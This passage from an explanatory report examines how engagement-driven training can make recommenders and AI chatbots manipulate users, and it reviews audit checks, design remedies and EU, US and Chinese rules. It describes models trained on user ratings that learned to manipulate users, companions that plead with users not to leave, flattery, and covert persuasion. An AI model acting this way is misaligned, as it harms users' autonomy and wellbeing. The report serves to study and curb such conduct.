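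All three projects supply a goal and observe the behaviour. That suits an experiment, but an auditor usually sees the behaviour without knowing the goal. Two assistants might send the bereaved woman the same sentence, even though one company trains its model on whether her problem was solved and the other on whether she comes back tomorrow. No test of that sentence can distinguish the two assistants, though their later versions may behave very differently.

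### Four checks an auditor could run

The first check is what the loop optimises. It draws on Carroll and colleagues, who list incentives as one axis of manipulation, and Yue and colleagues, who call for audits of system prompts and implicit goals. An auditor would ask for the training rewards and their weights, the standing instructions, and the figures that staff use to choose between versions. The last item is an inference, based on how product tests can steer users without anyone planning it. An outsider without access to those records could look for changes over time in how a chatbot answers the same prompts, as Velez and colleagues suggest. The first check wrongly clears a companion chatbot that learned from romantic fiction to plead with users, if its company never rewarded longer conversations.

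The next criterion is whether the effect survives disclosure. The method comes from the DISARM experiment, but it is an inference that surviving disclosure is a sign of legitimate influence. An auditor could tell a random half of volunteers what the assistant is trying to do, and how, before they use it. If the effect disappears among those who were told, it probably depended on their not knowing. But a plea that works because people are polite may still work after disclosure and still be manipulative. The test can also count against harmless influence. For example, a player may enjoy a game less after learning when it gets easier.

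An auditor could also ask whether users endorse the influence after a delay. This test is mostly an inference from the endorsement criterion, though Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about a change once it has happened. The studies of assistants don't show whether users would still endorse the influence later. Participants in the DISARM experiment rated the agent's advice again immediately after learning its hidden aim. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect was so small. A useful test would explain the influence to users, keep them off the assistant for some weeks, and then ask whether they endorse it. It would still fail to detect manipulation of someone who was thoroughly convinced by the hidden arguments and glad to hold the new opinion.

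The fourth check, how easily users can leave, is also an inference. Continued use is a poor measure of it. In the basic income experiment, people who received hidden arguments became less willing to keep using the chatbot but used it as much as everyone else, possibly because all participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. An auditor could instead count the messages between a user's goodbye and the end of the chat, time how long it takes to cancel, and test whether people can take their history elsewhere. The last test is practical, since Velez and colleagues had participants bring a summary of their preferences from their usual AI. Flattery can easily pass this check because a flattered user can close the app with one tap but doesn't want to.

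The auditor has to learn the objective first, because they can't disclose what they don't know. If a company told volunteers that its coach "adapts to you" but not that it maximises app openings, the disclosure check would test the wrong message, and volunteers who approved when asked the delayed question would be approving a system nobody had described to them.

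## What designs and rules would keep such a loop working for the user?

An auditor may find out what a loop optimises, but somebody then has to choose a better objective. Engineers have proposed several, but the best-studied ones have worked only partly, in simulations. Laws on such loops mostly restrict what users see, and few cover the objective.

### Penalising changes in what users want

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. Engineers train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model infers those users' preferences from their choices, which requires an assumption about how people choose, and then simulates how their preferences would change with the new recommender.

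The researchers judge which changes are unwanted against two "safe" baselines: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. Random selection serves as a proxy for having no recommender. The training objective adds up how much users would value the chosen items under their current preferences and under each baseline. In the ten-session feed, adding only the ratings the user would give when calm to those given in the moment brings provoking items to 16 points and soothing ones to 40, so the software soothes the user.

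Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who drift toward tastes that are easy to satisfy. The table gives the average total value of the items to users, judged by each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
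| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Many steps ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned far ahead got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes toward content they would originally have got nothing from. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%. The researchers call that loss slight, though a company might consider it large.

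These figures come from the simulation's true rules for how users change, which no company would have. With a model learned from records instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher. But the estimated total for an unpenalised one was 7.17 when the true total was 3.36, so a company relying on such a model could badly underestimate the damage.

The baselines have problems too. Measuring against the user's starting preferences makes every change suspect, including a taste the user wanted to acquire. A random feed also influences the user. With the two items in the feed example, it has a 50% chance of provoking the user in the first session and an 87.5% chance within three, so the method would treat much of the restlessness as natural.

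### Planning less far ahead

In the same simulation, when there was no penalty, cutting the recommender's horizon to a single step weakened its push on users but didn't change the direction. With the penalty, planning ahead gave the better result (a total of 16.05 against 12.90), because a one-step recommender can't choose an item for where it will lead. A short horizon is therefore a sensible precaution only when the objective ignores what users used to want.

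It offers even less protection with AI assistants. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' ratings, and the models learned to manipulate those users in conversations of one or two exchanges.

### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the horizon alone and change what counts toward the score. They protect a "delicate state", such as a user's preferences, for which it is hard to specify a goal and which deliberate action can easily harm. Write *a* for an action, *ā* for a default action, and *Z* for the delicate state that follows. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z after a). A path-specific objective instead maximises:

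U(a, Z after ā)

The software gets credit for what its action achieves, but its score is calculated as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under the default.

In their toy example, an agent wants an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way because its score is calculated as if the person were still there. But if this second agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way.

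The feed would behave similarly if its designers treated mood as delicate and assumed it stayed the same. For a calm user, a provoking item would count as 8 minutes in every session and a soothing one as 12, so the feed would show soothing items. A user who arrived restless would still get provoking items, because the objective removes the reward for making someone restless but not the reward for exploiting restlessness that is already there.

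Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests.

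The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people withstand influences from many directions. The experiment in which X's algorithm shifted users' political priorities within seven weeks gives reason to doubt this. Moods are probably even less stable than political beliefs.

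### Letting users set the target

A designer can let the user choose the target, as the Groningen music player does when a melancholy listener asks to stay melancholy. People use settings like these. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's phone experiment, participants set limits on their own phone use.

Setting a target for the loop doesn't determine how the loop reaches it. If a man asks a companion chatbot to make his evenings less lonely, it could encourage him to ring his sister, or it could become what he talks to every night. Both would lower the loneliness he reports, but only the first would leave him with someone to talk to if the company shut the app down.

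It also matters when the user sets the target. Someone who sets a limit at breakfast may lift it at midnight. A designer could make stricter limits take effect at once and looser ones wait until the next day. This favours the choice made at breakfast, but it inconveniences a person whose plans have really changed. Anyone who never opens the settings gets whatever target the company picked.

### Asking later

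Instant ratings reward whatever feels good at the time. A rating given a week later can reflect what happened next, such as whether a bank rejected the business plan the model had praised. Waiting a week for each rating is slow, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on ratings given after a simulated outcome of the advice. In a study with real users, these models helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings, and people were more satisfied with them.

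This works best where someone can predict the outcome of the advice. A good outcome is harder to define for a person who came to talk about a divorce. Real delayed ratings are also sparse. One rating at the end of a week may cover hundreds of replies, which makes it hard to determine during training which replies led to it, and the people a system harmed most may have left before being asked.

### What developers promise

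OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention", and that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. In the same post, it said that it looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Returning is also a form of engagement, so OpenAI gave up time spent as a proxy but still relies on a measure of engagement. In October 2025, it added a section to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to discourage behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

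Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) comes closer to the philosophers' criteria. It permits appeals to emotion only when they are "accurate and relevant", which is nearly Noggle's test of fit. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and treats influence that Claude "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing" as a sign that something has gone wrong. Its test for reliance is whether users would endorse that reliance on reflection.

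There is little public evidence that models comply, and much of it comes from the companies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard on emotional reliance in 97% of difficult test conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and software scored the responses. Outside tests such as *CogManip* can check how a model behaves in invented scenarios, but they can't check whether a company keeps a promise about what it measures.

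### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. To apply its first ban, a regulator has to show four things:

1. Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Distortion: the objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
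3. Decision: someone therefore decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. Harm: this causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it applies whatever technique the system uses.

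The words "or the effect" mean the rule could cover a company that trains a companion to prolong conversations, even if the company didn't intend to distort anyone's judgment. But the word "purposefully" might exclude that company, since nobody may have chosen the technique the companion learned. If the companion pleads with a user who is logging off, a few more messages are hardly significant harm, unless the regulator considers the total effect over many evenings. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a social situation.

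Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the article for leaving its main terms undefined. Legislators later dropped one of these, "personality traits", but kept "subliminal", "manipulative", "deceptive" and "informed decision". The European Commission explained the terms in 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts. Franklin and colleagues would call a technique subliminal if people are likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their decisions or values. That would cover the example feed's partly hidden steering. Their definition of an informed decision is less helpful because it requires that nobody manipulated the person, which is circular in a rule meant to identify manipulation.

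Their strongest objection is that the article protects behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone wants now and affect their decisions only much later. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, for example, people who discussed personal matters became more likely to say they would confide in an AI, but a regulator would struggle to point to any one decision the chatbot had distorted.

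### Two EU proposals

The European Commission has proposed two further laws, and neither is in force. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would replace existing consumer law on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its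 Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). This matters for feeds and companions, which mostly take people's time rather than their money.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and daily streak rewards. It also covers some AI interactions. A Chinese report on a leaked draft, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), describes these as features that simulate a relationship to keep people interacting. Companies would mainly have to let users switch such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in.

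The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that the definition begs the question, because books and television can also lead to "excessive" use. The proposal does need a standard for what is excessive, and one could be the user's own earlier answer. An evening session would then be excessive if it ran past the limit the user set that morning.

The proposal is weaker on vulnerability. It would recognise circumstances as well as age and disability, but only if they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Grief might qualify, while ordinary tiredness or loneliness probably would not. Its ban on harmful personalised pricing applies only when the company knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. Companies needn't process extra data to find out and, as in the gambling cases, have a reason not to.

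The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The evidence for this memory rule is thin. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference, though the participants were adults. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, when a model can learn to be agreeable.

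### Companion laws in the United States and China

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that people can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator, and that New York and Connecticut have passed their own laws. An earlier version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part.

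Telling people that a chatbot is a machine addresses only one kind of covertness, because it doesn't tell them what the company built the chatbot to achieve.

US states are also using general laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. No court has upheld these allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

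China's rules on human-like AI services go further. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services offering "sustained emotional interaction", but not to customer service or work assistants. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) lists reminders after two hours of continuous use, pop-ups when a user shows signs of dependency, and intervention in cases of extreme distress. China also bans AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

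郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that providers also may not please users excessively, induce emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, or manipulate their emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions. The same list bans content that the state considers a threat to national security or the socialist system, so the rules protect state interests as well as users. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* says that companies may not train models on sensitive personal data from users' conversations with AI companions.

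### Which rules reach the objective?

The table matches each rule with the criteria it mainly relies on. The matches are approximate because none of these laws follows the philosophers' categories.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main criteria | Regulates the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | In force | Covertness, reasoning, harm | No |
| AI Act, vulnerability | In force | Vulnerability, harm | No |
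| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Reasoning | No |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | Endorsement, harm | No, but users could switch features off |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Vulnerability, harm | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Covertness, vulnerability | No |
| China's rules | In force | Incentive, reasoning, vulnerability | Partly |

In the AI Act, the word "objective" refers to the aim of distorting behaviour, not a training target. A company may train a system to maximise minutes of use as long as the result doesn't meet the other conditions in the relevant article.

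China's rules come closest. The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reports in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) that providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that maximises chat length could reply that its goal is long chats and that dependence is a side effect. The ban would apply to that company only if officials treated the predictable result of a training reward as a goal. The rules also require safety assessments and algorithm filings, which might let officials check for this if the filings include training rewards.

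Even a clear ban on maximising minutes would let a company maximise daily returns instead.
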